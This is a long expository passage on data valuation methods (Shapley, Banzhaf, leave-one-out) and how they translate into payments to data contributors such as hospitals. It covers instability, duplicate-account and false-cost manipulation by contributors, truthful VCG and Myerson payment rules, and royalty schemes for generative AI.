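Diehl and Wilson varied one choice at a time: how to score small groups, whether to measure regression error as a mean square or its root, and how to weigh false positives. Between 2% and 5% of records moved into or out of the lowest-valued tenth, depending on the dataset and the choice. Banzhaf rankings were much steadier than Shapley rankings when the treatment of small groups changed, but about as unstable under the other two changes. Some of these choices are easy to overlook. For instance, the software package for the OpenDataVal benchmark ignores groups of fewer than five examples by default.

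A dishonest analyst could exploit this freedom by trying several defensible scores and reporting the one that favours a chosen contributor. Diehl and Wilson show that this takes little more computation than an honest comparison of the same scores. The buyer and the contributors should therefore agree on the score before anyone sees the values.

When Tamine and colleagues compared accuracy and F1 on a credit dataset, the rank correlation was −0.47 for Shapley and 0.87 for Banzhaf. Banzhaf was steadier on seven of their eight datasets. The exception was Pol, where its correlation was 0.40 and Shapley's was 0.67. They used only 100 training examples and 50 test cases per dataset, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger datasets.

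They also propose a measure of this sensitivity. Many scores for yes-or-no classifiers are approximately weighted sums of two quantities: the share of cases that the model correctly labels positive, and the share that it labels positive, correctly or not. Each training example has a semivalue for each quantity, and these two values locate it as a point in a plane. Choosing a score means choosing a direction in the plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. The measure, R_p, is the average angle the direction must turn before p pairs of examples swap places in the ranking, scaled so that the maximum is 1. Computing it requires no further training once the semivalues for the two quantities are known. It does not cover scores such as log loss, which depend on the predicted probabilities.

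### Choosing and preparing the data

A larger validation set reduces chance errors, but it can still contain the wrong mix of patients. Jahagirdar and colleagues found that a split of 105 to 95 between two classes was enough to give examples of the larger class higher values on average. They also replaced part of the validation set with records from one of five contributors. At 50% overlap, the contributor with the most data fell from the highest value to a very low one. At 75%, the contributor whose records were in the validation set had a very high value.

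One proposal is to value data without a separate validation set. To score a group of examples, the analyst leaves out each one in turn, trains on the rest of the group, and checks how well the model predicts the missing example. The method uses a form of regression for which a formula gives these results without retraining. The resulting values were about as good as ordinary ones for weighting training examples and often better for finding wrong labels.

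This has a serious drawback for payments. Each group is tested on its own data, so a hospital that always makes the same coding error could score well because its errors are predictable. Patients whose outcomes are easy to predict would also raise the score. Even a small, independently checked validation set is safer when contributors have money at stake.

How the training data is prepared also affects the values. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, removed entries from nine datasets and handled the gaps with 12 common methods, such as inserting the average or dropping the incomplete column. The choice of method changed the rankings under LOO, Banzhaf and two approximations of Shapley. In one example with truncated Monte Carlo, the rank correlation between two gap-handling methods was only 0.32. Some of the difference may be sampling error,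 which one can measure by valuing the data twice with the same gap-handling method. Some may also be legitimate, since dropping a column changes what the model can learn.

They also found that rare groups often had low values. In a dataset where 91.3% of the examples belonged to one class, the two Shapley approximations gave lower values to the rarer class. In German credit data, removing the records that the same two methods valued lowest reduced the share of women.

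Naggita and LaChance conclude that leave-one-out and Shapley-based values alone are unsuitable for setting fair payments. A buyer who controls how the data is prepared could lower the price, and people from under-represented groups could be underpaid. They suggest that prices fixed in advance, independently of any model, may often be fairer.

They also propose a standard document, the DValCard, to accompany any use of data values. It has six sections: an introduction, a flowchart of the system, the data, the valuation method, the results, and an ethical statement with recommendations. In their sample card, for a dataset of handwritten digits, they warn against using the reported values to select data, because accuracy fell when they did so. A card lets contributors see which choices to question, though it does not make the values more stable.

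### What counts as one contributor

When a hospital is treated as a single player, its Shapley value can differ from the sum of its records' values. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the hospital's value can also change when another contributor reorganises.

Suppose the score depends only on the number of equal batches of data, and is 16, 24, 28 and 30 for one, two, three and four batches. If two firms hold two batches each, each firm's Shapley value is 15. If the second firm then splits into two companies with one batch each, the first firm's value falls to 14, even though its data haven't changed, and the two new companies have values totaling 16. The first firm adds 24 to the score if it joins first, 12 if second and 6 if third, so its average contribution is (24 + 12 + 6)/3 = 14.

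Lee and colleagues prove that splitting a group raises its expected total when returns diminish in a certain way, as they do in this example. They then add an axiom, faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the other examples are grouped. The only rule that satisfies faithfulness and group versions of the usual four axioms is to add up the Shapley values of the group's individual examples. Under this rule, each batch in the example is worth 7.5 points, so each firm gets 15 whether or not anyone splits.

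Valuing single examples brings back the problem of scoring tiny groups and takes far more computation. Lee and colleagues give a method that estimates a large group's total directly. Adding up the values of single examples also does not protect against extra copies of the same data. The contract should therefore specify the unit being valued, including whether companies under common ownership count as one.

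### Confidence intervals and fairness guarantees

Estimated values also contain sampling error if the analyst has used only some of the joining orders. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) separates this error from the error due to finite data. The paper covers the importance of input variables, not contributors, but the distinction is useful for both. Once the analyst has sampled enough groups, sampling more barely narrows the interval, and only more data will narrow it further.

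*Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) derives confidence intervals for the Shapley values of input variables in linear regression, and a test for the difference between two values. Comparing two contributors likewise requires an interval for the difference between their values. Both values are estimated from the same validation cases and training runs, so their separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

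Zhou and colleagues ask how accurate estimates must be to remain approximately fair. For example, contributors with equal true values should have nearly equal estimates. They define a fidelity score for each contributor,

fᵢ = (|φᵢ| + ξ)² / variance of the estimate,

where ξ sets how much absolute error is acceptable for values near zero. If the estimates share joining orders, the probability that any of the fairness conditions fails is at most n/(ε²f), where f is the lowest fidelity score and ε is the acceptable relative error.

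This guarantee requires very precise estimates. With ten contributors, an acceptable error of 20%, a failure probability of 5%, and ξ = 0, the lowest fidelity score must be at least 5,000, so a value of 3 points needs a standard error of at most 0.04. If errors are normally distributed, a standard error of about 0.21 would be enough, which takes about one twenty-fifth as many samples. Neither figure includes errors from the validation set or from the choice of score.

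### Contributors that supply random samples

A hospital may hold a million records but release only 500, chosen at random, for each training round. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, therefore estimate both the average and the variance of a contributor's Shapley value over repeated samples.

They illustrate this with three contributors and two rounds of sampling. The estimated values are 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5 in the first round and 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 in the second. The third contributor has the highest average, 3.5, but also the highest variance, and it ranks below the second contributor in the second round. If the hospitals were paid on a single round, their payments would depend partly on chance in the sampling.

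The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of rounds. On wine data divided among ten contributors, increasing the rounds from 10 to 200 reduced the variance by 94%. If access to new records is limited, the analyst can draw one pool from each contributor and resample from it. With a limit of 2,500 records, 200 rounds of resampling gave a variance about 24 times lower than four rounds with fresh data. However, resampling cannot correct for an unusual pool. When each round used more joining orders, increasing the resampled rounds from 50 to 200 brought no improvement.

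### Checks before paying

1. Fix the score, the baseline, the treatment of small groups, the preparation of the data and the unit of valuation in writing before calculating any values.
2. Divide one contributor's data at random into two equal halves and value them as separate contributors in a trial run. The gap between their values shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.
3. Repeat the valuation with new random seeds and, if the values are estimates, new joining orders. Then resample the validation cases, keeping each case's results for all models together.
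4. Recalculate the values under every score that the parties considered reasonable. Stored predictions are usually enough for this. Different ways of preparing the data require retraining.
5. Calculate an interval for each value and for each difference that affects a payment. If the interval for a difference includes zero, the data do not support paying one contributor more than the other.
6. Convert the intervals into money. At $10,000 a point, a standard error of 0.9 points is $9,000, which the parties can compare with the cost of checking more validation cases.

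If a contributor's value changes sign in the third or fourth check, neither a bonus nor a penalty is justified. More training runs may settle the sign if it changed because of randomness in training, and more validation cases may settle it if the validation set was too small. If the sign depends on which score is used, more computation will not help, and the parties have to negotiate.

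## Turning values into payments

At $1,000 a point, the three hospitals' 31 points are worth $31,000 to the buyer. Under Shapley, A and B receive $14,333 each and C receives $2,333, which adds up to the full amount. Under LOO, A and B receive $3,000 each and C owes $1,000, so the buyer keeps most of the money. The buyer could also drop C and revalue the other two.

| Rule | A | B | C | Buyer keeps |
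|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $14,333 | $14,333 | $2,333 | $0 |
| LOO | $3,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 | $26,000 |
| Shapley without C | $16,000 | $16,000 | – | $0 |
| LOO without C | $2,000 | $2,000 | – | $28,000 |

A and B would therefore want C removed from the pool under Shapley but kept in it under LOO. Under LOO, removing C would cut their pay by a third, because their clean records would no longer have C's errors to offset.

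To reach such figures, the parties have to agree on the size of the pool, how much money a score is worth, and how to treat negative values and costs.

### From score to revenue

Revenue rarely rises in a straight line with accuracy, so a fixed rate per point, though convenient, can give the wrong payments. Suppose the buyer can sell the classifier for $31,000 if it gains at least 31 points, and otherwise not at all. Only A and B together, or all three hospitals, reach that level. The Shapley values are then $15,500 each for A and B and nothing for C. The LOO values of A and B are $31,000 each, because the sale falls through if either leaves, so a buyer paying LOO values would owe twice what it earns. The analyst should therefore convert every group's score into revenue before calculating the values.

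Nobody observes the revenue of models that never go on sale. *Dealer* (2020), a design for a marketplace that sells trained models in several versions, uses a survey in which each potential buyer names the version it wants and the most it would pay. The broker then uses the answers to set prices that maximize revenue without letting buyers get a better version for less by combining worse ones. Respondents have a reason to understate what they would pay, but a price curve from such a survey is still a better basis for valuing the smaller groups than an arbitrary rate per point.

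### Fair shares and bargaining power

LOO pay is close to what a buyer with more bargaining power would offer. Once B and C have signed, losing A would cost the buyer $3,000, so the buyer has no reason to pay A more than that, and it can use the same argument with B. The buyer can do this only because the hospitals negotiate separately. If A and B refused together, the buyer would lose $21,000.

The price can fall even further. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, model a platform that buys data about consumers' willingness to pay for a product and sells it to the producer. Each consumer's data also reveals something about similar consumers. The platform has to compensate a consumer only for the harm she suffers from her own disclosure, which may be small if most of the information is already available from other people's data. As the number of consumers grows,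 the gap between the value of the data and its price widens, and in the limit the platform captures the full value.

The price in that model follows the seller's loss from supplying the data, whereas LOO measures the buyer's loss from going without it. In a separate negotiation, the seller would accept no less than its loss, and the buyer would pay no more than its loss. If supplying its records costs hospital A $500 and going without them would cost the buyer $3,000, the price should fall between those two amounts.

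Shapley is the better measure of who produced the score. Either A or B could have supplied the first 30 points, and there is no good reason to treat each of them as the one who came last. LOO pay can also leave the buyer with only C's data. If collecting the records costs each hospital $5,000, neither A nor B will do it for $3,000.

The argument for LOO is that it does not reward duplication. Under Shapley, B receives $14,333 for records that add $3,000 to the buyer's revenue, so hospitals have a strong incentive to collect records that another hospital already has.

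Both calculations leave out the buyer, the developer who supplies the algorithm and the computing power. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose adding the developer as a player without whom no group earns anything. For the three hospitals, the developer's Shapley value is then $20,917, A and B get $4,917 each, and C gets $250. The developer's share is half when contributions add up, and it grows as contributors become replaceable. If any one of n identical suppliers is enough, the developer's share is n/(n + 1). The division therefore reflects some bargaining power while still paying out the full value. Oddly, dropping C would improve the model but leave the developer with $250 less, because the developer would lose a fallback supplier.

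Wang, Deng and colleagues use the developer's value only to set the size of the contributors' pool, which is $10,083 here. They then divide the pool in proportion to the original values, so C receives $759 instead of $250.

### Negative values

Few hospitals would sign a contract under which they might owe the buyer money, so most payment rules need a floor. The simplest floor raises negative values to zero, but then the payments no longer add up to the pool.

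In the earlier case where revenue grows with the square of the gain in accuracy, the Shapley values are $15,925 each for A and B and −$849 for C. If the buyer raises C's payment to zero and changes nothing else, it pays out $31,849, which is more than its revenue of $31,000. Wang, Deng and colleagues rescale the remaining values to fit the pool, which leaves A and B with $15,500 each, so the two hospitals with clean data bear the cost of C's errors. Dropping C and recalculating the values gives A and B $16,516 each, because the model is more accurate without C's data and earns more. If a contributor's negative value is well established, dropping the contributor is better than setting its payment to zero.

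A floor of zero also makes the buyer pay for random error. Suppose a contributor's true value is zero and its estimate has a standard error of $900. If the contributor had to pay when the estimate was negative, the errors would cancel out over many valuations. With the floor, it receives about $360 on average, and a hundred such contributors would cost the buyer about $36,000. The buyer also overpays when the analyst applies the floor to each of a model's outputs separately, because a source that helps with one output and harms another equally gets paid for the first and loses nothing on the second.

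### Costs and privacy

Data values measure the data's benefit to the model and exclude the cost of supplying it. Suppose preparing the records costs A $5,000, B $1,000 and C nothing. Subtracting these costs from the group scores before computing the values lowers each hospital's value by exactly its own cost, under both Data Shapley and leave-one-out, so each hospital still bears its costs in full.

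The alternative is to reimburse the $6,000 first and divide the remaining $25,000 by Shapley value. A then receives $16,559, B $12,559 and C $1,882. Reimbursing costs is reasonable if A's patients are harder to reach, but less so if A is just badly organised. It also gives hospitals a reason to overstate their costs.

Ghorbani and Zou point out that Data Shapley leaves out privacy and people's personal association with their data. They do not propose that people "should be exactly compensated by their value", and they consider the values more useful for the insight they give. Paying exactly by value would, for example, have meant charging the Nottingham health centre, perhaps only because it had unusual patients.

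*Dealer* adds a payment for privacy risk. Each model comes with a privacy parameter, ε, and a larger ε means weaker protection. Owners state the largest ε they accept for their base pay, which is proportional to their Shapley value. If the broker wants to use their data in a less private model, it pays extra. In the simplest version, the extra pay is

ρ × base pay × (ε of the model − ε the owner accepts),

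where ρ sets how much the owner charges for risk. With base pay of $100, ρ = 0.5, a limit of 1 and a model with ε = 3, the owner receives another $100. Because the extra pay is a multiple of base pay, someone whose record adds nothing to the model gets nothing for the risk, even if the record is just as sensitive.

The broker also has a fixed budget for compensation, and it looks for the group of owners with the highest total Shapley value that it can afford. That total doesn't account for overlap in the owners' data, so the broker can pay for the same information twice.

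### When valuation costs more than the pool

Someone has to pay for the training runs used to calculate the values. With eight contributors and $500 a run, LOO costs $4,500 and exact Shapley values cost $127,500. If the payment pool is $100,000, the exact calculation costs more than the pool itself. The table compares some cheaper options.

| Method for eight contributors | Training runs | Cost |
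|---|---|---|
| LOO | 9 | $4,500 |
| Exact Shapley | 255 | $127,500 |
| Shapley from 10 sampled orders | at most 71 | $35,500 |
| Shapley from 64 sampled orders, reusing scores | about 186 | $93,000 |
| Exact Shapley for four pairs of contributors | 15 | $7,500 |
| Exact Shapley on a model with 1/175 of the compute | 255 small runs | $730 |

Even with sampling, the runs for ten orders of contributors cost over a third of the pool. If the standard deviation of a contributor's marginal contributions equals their average, the standard error of its pay is then about 32%. Sampling 64 orders reduces the standard error to about 12%, but the runs cost nearly the whole pool.

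Valuing groups first takes fewer training runs, but the grouping affects the pay. If the analyst treats hospitals A and B as one group, three runs are enough instead of seven, but C's pay rises from $2,333 to $4,500. Someone must also divide the group's money between A and B. Lee and colleagues showed that contributors can exploit the effect of grouping by splitting up. Their remedy is to add up the values of single examples. Even with their shortcut for large groups, this takes a number of training runs roughly proportional to the number of examples, which is far too expensive at $500 per run.

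Small proxy models save the most compute. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Models with 57 million parameters generally ranked the datasets much as models with 760 million did, using 175 times less compute. The smallest models, which used 370 times less, were unreliable on two of the six tests. The saving was much smaller when the team used proxies to select training data, because the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

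Training settings can also change which dataset looks better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version looked better. They recommend training the small proxy model with a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a one-billion-parameter model whose settings they tuned separately for each dataset.

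These results concern whole datasets, and a ranking of datasets isn't enough to set payments. A proxy can rank contributors correctly and still give a wrong estimate of how much two of them overlap, which determines most of the pay in the three-hospital example. The very low learning rate may make this worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues say it works because the curvature of the loss then hardly matters, but curvature also makes examples interact within a training step. A sensible compromise is to calculate the shares on proxies, set the pool from the full-size model, and check one or two of the largest LOO values at full size. For eight contributors, this costs under $2,500.

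### A price per token

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, combine several of these shortcuts. Their proxy is a logistic regression on simple word features, and they estimate Shapley values from 64 orders with a cache of earlier scores. The price of a source is

base price × number of tokens × (1 + β × quality score),

where β sets how much quality counts. The quality score runs from 0 to 1. By default, LOO on the proxy makes up 35% of it, a measure of text quality 25%, and Shapley values and influence functions 20% each.

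This price can't be negative, so even a harmful source earns the base rate for every token. The formula also rescales each component so that the worst source gets 0 and the best gets 1, however close together they are. If A and B score 1, C scores 0, all three supply the same number of tokens and β is 1, C receives half as much as A. Out of $31,000, C would receive $6,200, whereas it would receive $2,333 under Shapley and owe $1,000 under LOO.

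The evidence for the method is thin. The main test used 12 training examples from each of three datasets. LOO on the proxy had an average rank correlation of 0.986 with the reference, and Shapley had −0.042, but the reference was itself LOO on the proxy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement shows only internal consistency. A more practical part of the proposal is a tamper-evident record of the data and the training steps. Contributors could use it to check whether anybody had altered the records later, but not whether the values were right.

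### Royalties for generated content

A generative model has no single accuracy to divide. Wang, Deng and colleagues therefore value each output separately. For an image or text x, the score of a group of copyright owners is

v(S) = log [probability of x after training on S / probability of x under a base model],

where the base model has seen only public-domain data. Each owner's royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all the values, with negative values set to zero. The developer keeps a fixed fraction of the revenue, and the owners divide the rest.

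In one experiment, the owners were four painters. The painter whose style an image resembled had the highest share, and when a prompt mixed styles, the royalties were spread among the painters involved. Another experiment treated five collections of text as the owners. For a medical abstract, a collection of similar abstracts had the highest value, while proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

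The shares were nearly equal when the model drew logos for brands that none of the owners had supplied. Wang, Deng and colleagues regard this as the desired result, but shares always add up to 100%, so the owners collect the full royalty even for an output they barely influenced. Tying the royalty pool for each output to the total v(N) would avoid this. It would still require converting log-probability to money, and the team says that the revenue each group would have earned is unknown.

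To reduce computation, a developer can calculate shares for a random sample of sales and apply the average to the day's income. This gives the right total on average if shares are unrelated to prices. The method still needs models trained on different groups of owners, and its designers expect it to work best with only a few owners. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) calls the calculation impractical for many data providers and instead applies Shapley values to the split between artists and the model.

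### Data made from other data

Shapley's symmetry axiom is a problem when one contributor's data is derived from another's. Suppose a data packager cleans and extends the records of several creators. Training on the original records raises the model's score by 30 points, training on the packager's version raises it by 32, and training on both raises it by 34. At $1,000 a point, Shapley gives the packager $18,000 and the creators $16,000 in total, although the packager could have produced nothing without the creators' records.

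Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, allow only the joining orders in which original data comes before derived data. The creators then receive $30,000, divided among them by the ordinary Shapley rule, and the packager receives $4,000, the amount by which its work improved the model. A single packager who joins last receives exactly its LOO value, so the method in effect combines the two rules. In an experiment where the packager only copied the original data, its share under ordinary Shapley grew with the number of copies, while under the asymmetric version it received only what the copies added.

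Zheng and colleagues also apply the method to data that arrives over time, always placing earlier data first. This ordering is useful for deciding which new records to keep, but harder to defend as a payment rule. If hospital A happened to deliver its records a month before hospital B, A would get $30,000 and B $2,000 for nearly identical data. A fixed order is well justified only when the later data depends on the earlier data.

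### Payment practice in 2026

Many ways of paying for training data don't require Data Shapley or leave-one-out calculations. The parties can agree a flat licence fee before training, without valuing the finished model. A usage-based fund can pay according to how often a system retrieves or cites a work, and a legal settlement can pay a set amount per work. The parties could still use marginal contributions to negotiate any of these sums.

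Licences also reach only some contributors. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper published in November, argues that licensing happens between the largest AI developers and the largest rightholders, leaving out individual creators and smaller developers. It instead proposes a levy, after the French AI company Mistral called for a European content levy earlier in the year. Companies that sell access to models trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from that access into a single fund. In return, rightholders could no longer opt out of training on this content, though they could still put their work behind a paywall and license it.

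Most of the fund would go to creators and rightholders through collective management organisations, which already collect their royalties, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media. These shares depend on the type of recipient rather than on a measured contribution to any model. That makes the levy cheap to run and workable for millions of contributors, but a work that greatly improved a model may earn no more than one that made it worse.

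Counting uses is becoming easier for systems that look up sources while they answer. Hardinges and Bejan (2026), in *Attribution in the Age of AI*, describe systems that label each retrieved passage and link claims in the answer to those passages. They also cite a study in which over 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models credited no source. Even complete citations would not measure marginal contribution. If hospitals A and B both published the same finding, a system might cite only A, and A would collect the whole payment even though B's page could have supported the answer equally well.

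## Copied data, false reports and truthful payment rules

Payments based on data values depend partly on what contributors tell the buyer. A contributor can register several accounts with the same data, overstate its costs, or submit different data while the analyst calculates the values. Leave-one-out (LOO) resists copying better than Data Shapley does, but both reward false cost reports and can reward false data.

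### Several accounts with the same data

Suppose two contributors hold the same data, and either copy alone gives the model a score of 1. Shapley divides the score equally among identical copies, so each contributor gets 1/2. If one contributor submits its copy through k accounts, there are k + 1 copies in all, so it collects k/(k + 1) and the honest contributor's pay falls to 1/(k + 1).

LOO pays everyone zero, with or without extra accounts, because another copy always remains when one is removed. The Banzhaf value, which weights all groups equally, gives each account 1/2ᵏ, because an account adds to the score only when it joins the empty group, one of the 2ᵏ groups it could join. The copier's k accounts therefore receive k/2ᵏ in total.

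| Copier's accounts | Shapley, copier | Shapley, other | Banzhaf, copier | Banzhaf, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/32 | 1/32 |

Under Banzhaf, the copier gains nothing from a second account, and further accounts lower its total. But if the buyer divides a fixed sum in proportion to the Banzhaf values, all k + 1 accounts get equal shares, and the copier again collects k/(k + 1). Any rule that pays identical accounts equally (symmetry) and pays out the whole sum (efficiency) gives the same result, so these two properties together make copying profitable in this example.

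Han and colleagues assume that scores have diminishing returns and that a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the same data. They prove that a copier's total Shapley value never falls as it adds accounts, and that it approaches v({i}), the score of the copier's data alone. This is because only the first of the copier's accounts to join a group adds anything. With more accounts, the first tends to join earlier, when the group is small and the data is worth more.

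In the three-hospital example, suppose hospital A registers twice and the copy changes no scores. At $1,000 a point, A's Shapley pay rises from $14,333 to $18,833, B's falls from $14,333 to $10,750, and C's falls from $2,333 to $1,417. If B also registers twice, A and B get $15,033 each, not much more than at the start, and C gets $933. Under LOO, A would lose its whole $3,000 by registering twice, because each of its accounts makes the other redundant.

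Anyone who obtains a copy of a competitor's data and registers it can also reduce that competitor's LOO value to zero.

### What the remedies give up

Han and colleagues' own remedy, the Robust Shapley value, gives less weight to small groups, where copying gains the most. For the three hospitals, it halves the weight on the empty group. A and B then get 9.33 points each and C gets 0.67, so the rule distributes only 19.33 of the 31 points. Disguising the copies with a little noise gains the copier almost nothing extra, as long as a disguised copy adds almost nothing to a group that already contains another copy.

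Anish Agarwal, Munther Dahleh and Tuhin Sarkar proposed a similarity discount for a data marketplace in 2019. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, give the formula as

φᵢ × exp(−γ × Σ similarity of i to j),

where the sum runs over the other accounts j, and γ sets the size of the penalty. In the two-contributor example, identical data has a similarity of 1. A second account stops being profitable when γ is at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Even at that level, two honest contributors get 0.375 each instead of 0.5, and a quarter of the money stays with the marketplace.

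The discount therefore penalises honest contributors whose data happen to be alike, such as two hospitals with similar patients. It also may not deter a copier that wants to drive a competitor out of the market. With γ = 1, registering a second account cuts the copier's pay from 0.18 to 0.09, but it cuts the other contributor's from 0.18 to 0.05.

Another approach is to charge for every account. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019), every seller must also submit a prediction task of its own and pay for the improvement that the pooled data brings on that task. A seller that submits copies of its data through extra accounts must do this for each account, and the extra charges offset the extra income. This excludes suppliers that have data but no use for a model. The proof also assumes that data becomes more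 valuable as the pool grows, which is the opposite of diminishing returns, though Ohrimenko and colleagues note that this assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

Falconer and colleagues keep the full payout by changing how the analyst scores a group. In their market, each seller supplies a variable, such as the recent output of a wind farm, and the buyer fits one linear regression to all the variables. To score a group, the analyst keeps that regression and fills in values for the variables outside the group. The analyst draws these values from their overall distribution, whatever the values in the group, so a variable gets credit only through its own coefficient. A noisy copy has a coefficient of zero when the original is present, so copying doesn't change anyone's pay. In existing markets, the analyst infers the missing values from the variables in the group, so a copy gets credit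 for information it shares with the original, even if the copy's coefficient is zero.

They tested this on simulated data from nine wind farms in South Carolina, where one farm bought the others' data to forecast its own output an hour ahead. When one seller added four copies of its variable, its income rose under the existing method and stayed the same under the new one. The similarity discount reduced the seller's income as it added copies, but it also paid the seller considerably less than the other methods did because the farms' outputs were naturally correlated.

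Under the new method, an honest seller whose readings are just a noisier version of another's also has a coefficient of zero and is paid nothing. When variables are strongly correlated and the sample is small, the coefficients and the payments based on them are unstable. The proof does not cover exact copies, because the data cannot determine how to split a coefficient between two identical variables. The method also needs a separate coefficient for each seller, so it does not directly apply to hospitals that all supply the same kind of record.

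### False cost reports

Fan and colleagues study sellers that lie about their costs. A platform decides how much data to take from each seller, and each seller j reports its cost per unit, ĉⱼ. The platform chooses the amounts fₖ to maximise

value to the buyers − Σ ĉₖfₖ,

where the sum runs over all the sellers. The platform knows what the data is worth to the buyers, so in this model the sellers can lie only about costs.

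Suppose hospitals A and B are the only sellers, and supplying records costs A $5,000 and B $8,000. Either hospital's records alone are worth $30,000 to the buyer, and both together are worth $32,000. Buying from A alone gives the largest surplus, $25,000. The platform scores each group by the largest surplus it could get by buying from that group's members.

LOO pays A nothing, because without A the platform would buy from B and reach the same accuracy. If A reports its true cost, it loses $5,000. It can avoid the loss by reporting a cost above $8,000, so that the platform buys from B instead. Shapley pays A and B $15,000 each, whichever of them supplies the data. A keeps $10,000 after costs if it reports its true cost, but if it reports a cost of $9,000, it supplies nothing and keeps the full $15,000.

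The problem is similar when the platform can take any amount from each seller. Under LOO, the effect on seller j's profit of a small increase in its reported cost is

(ĉⱼ − cⱼ) × dfⱼ/dĉⱼ + Σ ĉₖ × dfₖ/dĉⱼ,

where cⱼ is its true cost and the sum runs over the other sellers. If j is honest, the first term is zero, but the sum usually is not. When j reports a higher cost, the platform takes less from j and may take more from its competitors. The extra data raises the model's performance and therefore j's LOO payment, although the competitors bear the cost of supplying it. In a simulation with one buyer and three sellers, a seller with a true cost of 5 did best by reporting 9 under LOO and 8 under Shapley.

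### Myerson and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule also takes a leave-one-out difference, but in welfare instead of performance. Here welfare means the value to the buyers minus the other sellers' costs. Seller j receives

(welfare with j in the market) − (welfare without j).

With A in the market, the buyer gets $30,000 of value and B has no costs. Without A, the buyer gets the same $30,000, but B spends $8,000 to supply the data. A therefore receives 30,000 − (30,000 − 8,000) = $8,000. A's LOO value is zero because LOO measures only the change in the model's performance, not the $8,000 that B saves.

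After its $5,000 cost, A makes a profit of $3,000, which is the total surplus with A ($25,000) minus the surplus without A ($22,000). A cannot affect the surplus without A, so it earns the most when the platform maximizes the surplus with A. The platform is sure to do that only if A reports its true cost.

The Myerson rule pays a seller its reported cost plus an integral:

ĉⱼfⱼ(ĉⱼ) + ∫ fⱼ(u) du, with u running from ĉⱼ to infinity.

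Here fⱼ(u) is the amount of data the platform would buy if the seller reported a cost of u. The platform would buy A's data at any reported cost up to $8,000, so the integral adds $3,000 to A's $5,000, and the payment is again $8,000. Fan and colleagues prove that the two rules agree when the platform maximises welfare with no constraint on the amounts, and that Myerson pays the least of all rules under which sellers report truthfully and never lose money. VCG is easier to calculate because it needs only one alternative purchase plan for each seller, the best one without that seller. Myerson needs a plan for every higher cost the seller could have reported.

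These payments can add up to more than the data is worth. Fan and colleagues show that the buyers can cover them if returns diminish. Each VCG payment is then at most what the buyers would lose if that seller's data were removed and nothing else changed, and these losses add up to no more than the total value. Fan and colleagues call this condition sub-additivity, but sub-additivity alone does not guarantee that the buyers can cover the payments. In the earlier sub-additive example, three contributors score 1 alone, 1 in pairs and 2 all together. If they have no costs, VCG pays each of them 1, or 3 in total for a model worth 2.

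The shortfall can be large when datasets are complements. Suppose one hospital has scans and another has the matching diagnoses, together they are worth $20,000, and each costs $2,000 to supply. VCG pays each hospital $18,000, or $36,000 in total. The Myerson rule pays the least of any truthful rule, and it also pays $36,000 here, so the platform needs a subsidy or has to pass up some worthwhile purchases. Fan and colleagues leave open whether some way of charging the buyers can solve this, but they prove that if the buyers' values are private too, no rule can guarantee truthful reports, voluntary participation, no deficit and the best purchase together.

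VCG does not stop false accounts either. A hospital that owned both the scans and the diagnoses would receive $20,000, but it could raise that to $36,000 by registering them under two companies.

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, propose a truthful rule that reimburses agents for labelling data instead of paying for the data's value. Several agents, such as hospitals, train a shared model, and each wants it to be accurate on its own patients. Each agent describes its patients to a planner, which knows the labelling costs and decides how many examples each agent should label. An agent might misdescribe its patients to shift work to the others. But because the planner reimburses each agent's exact labelling costs, extra work costs the agent nothing, while a false description could leave the model inaccurate on its own patients.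 Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is the only truthful payment based on how much each agent contributes. Suppliers with no use for the model have no reason to take part, because their profit is always zero.

### False data during valuation

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a contributor in federated learning can train the final model on its real data and then use different data in the extra training runs used for valuation. This attack would not work if the analyst held all the data and did the retraining.

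Any rule that satisfies additivity, including LOO and Shapley, calculates a contributor's value as a weighted sum of group scores. A contributor can increase its value by raising scores with positive weights or lowering scores with negative weights, but only in training runs it takes part in. When the analyst values the contributor as one unit, the negative weights belong to groups without it, so it cannot lower those scores. It can if the analyst divides its data into blocks, values each block and adds up the results. To value one block, the analyst trains without that block, but the contributor still takes part through its other blocks. It can sabotage that run to make the missing block look more valuable than it is.

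Suppose a hospital has two overlapping blocks of data, and the model scores 31 with both and 30.9 when either one is removed. The blocks' LOO values add up to 0.2. If the hospital sabotages the two runs that each leave out one block, so that the model scores only 21 in each, the total rises to 20, 100 times as much. The same gain of 19.8 points would raise a Shapley value of 14 by only 141%.

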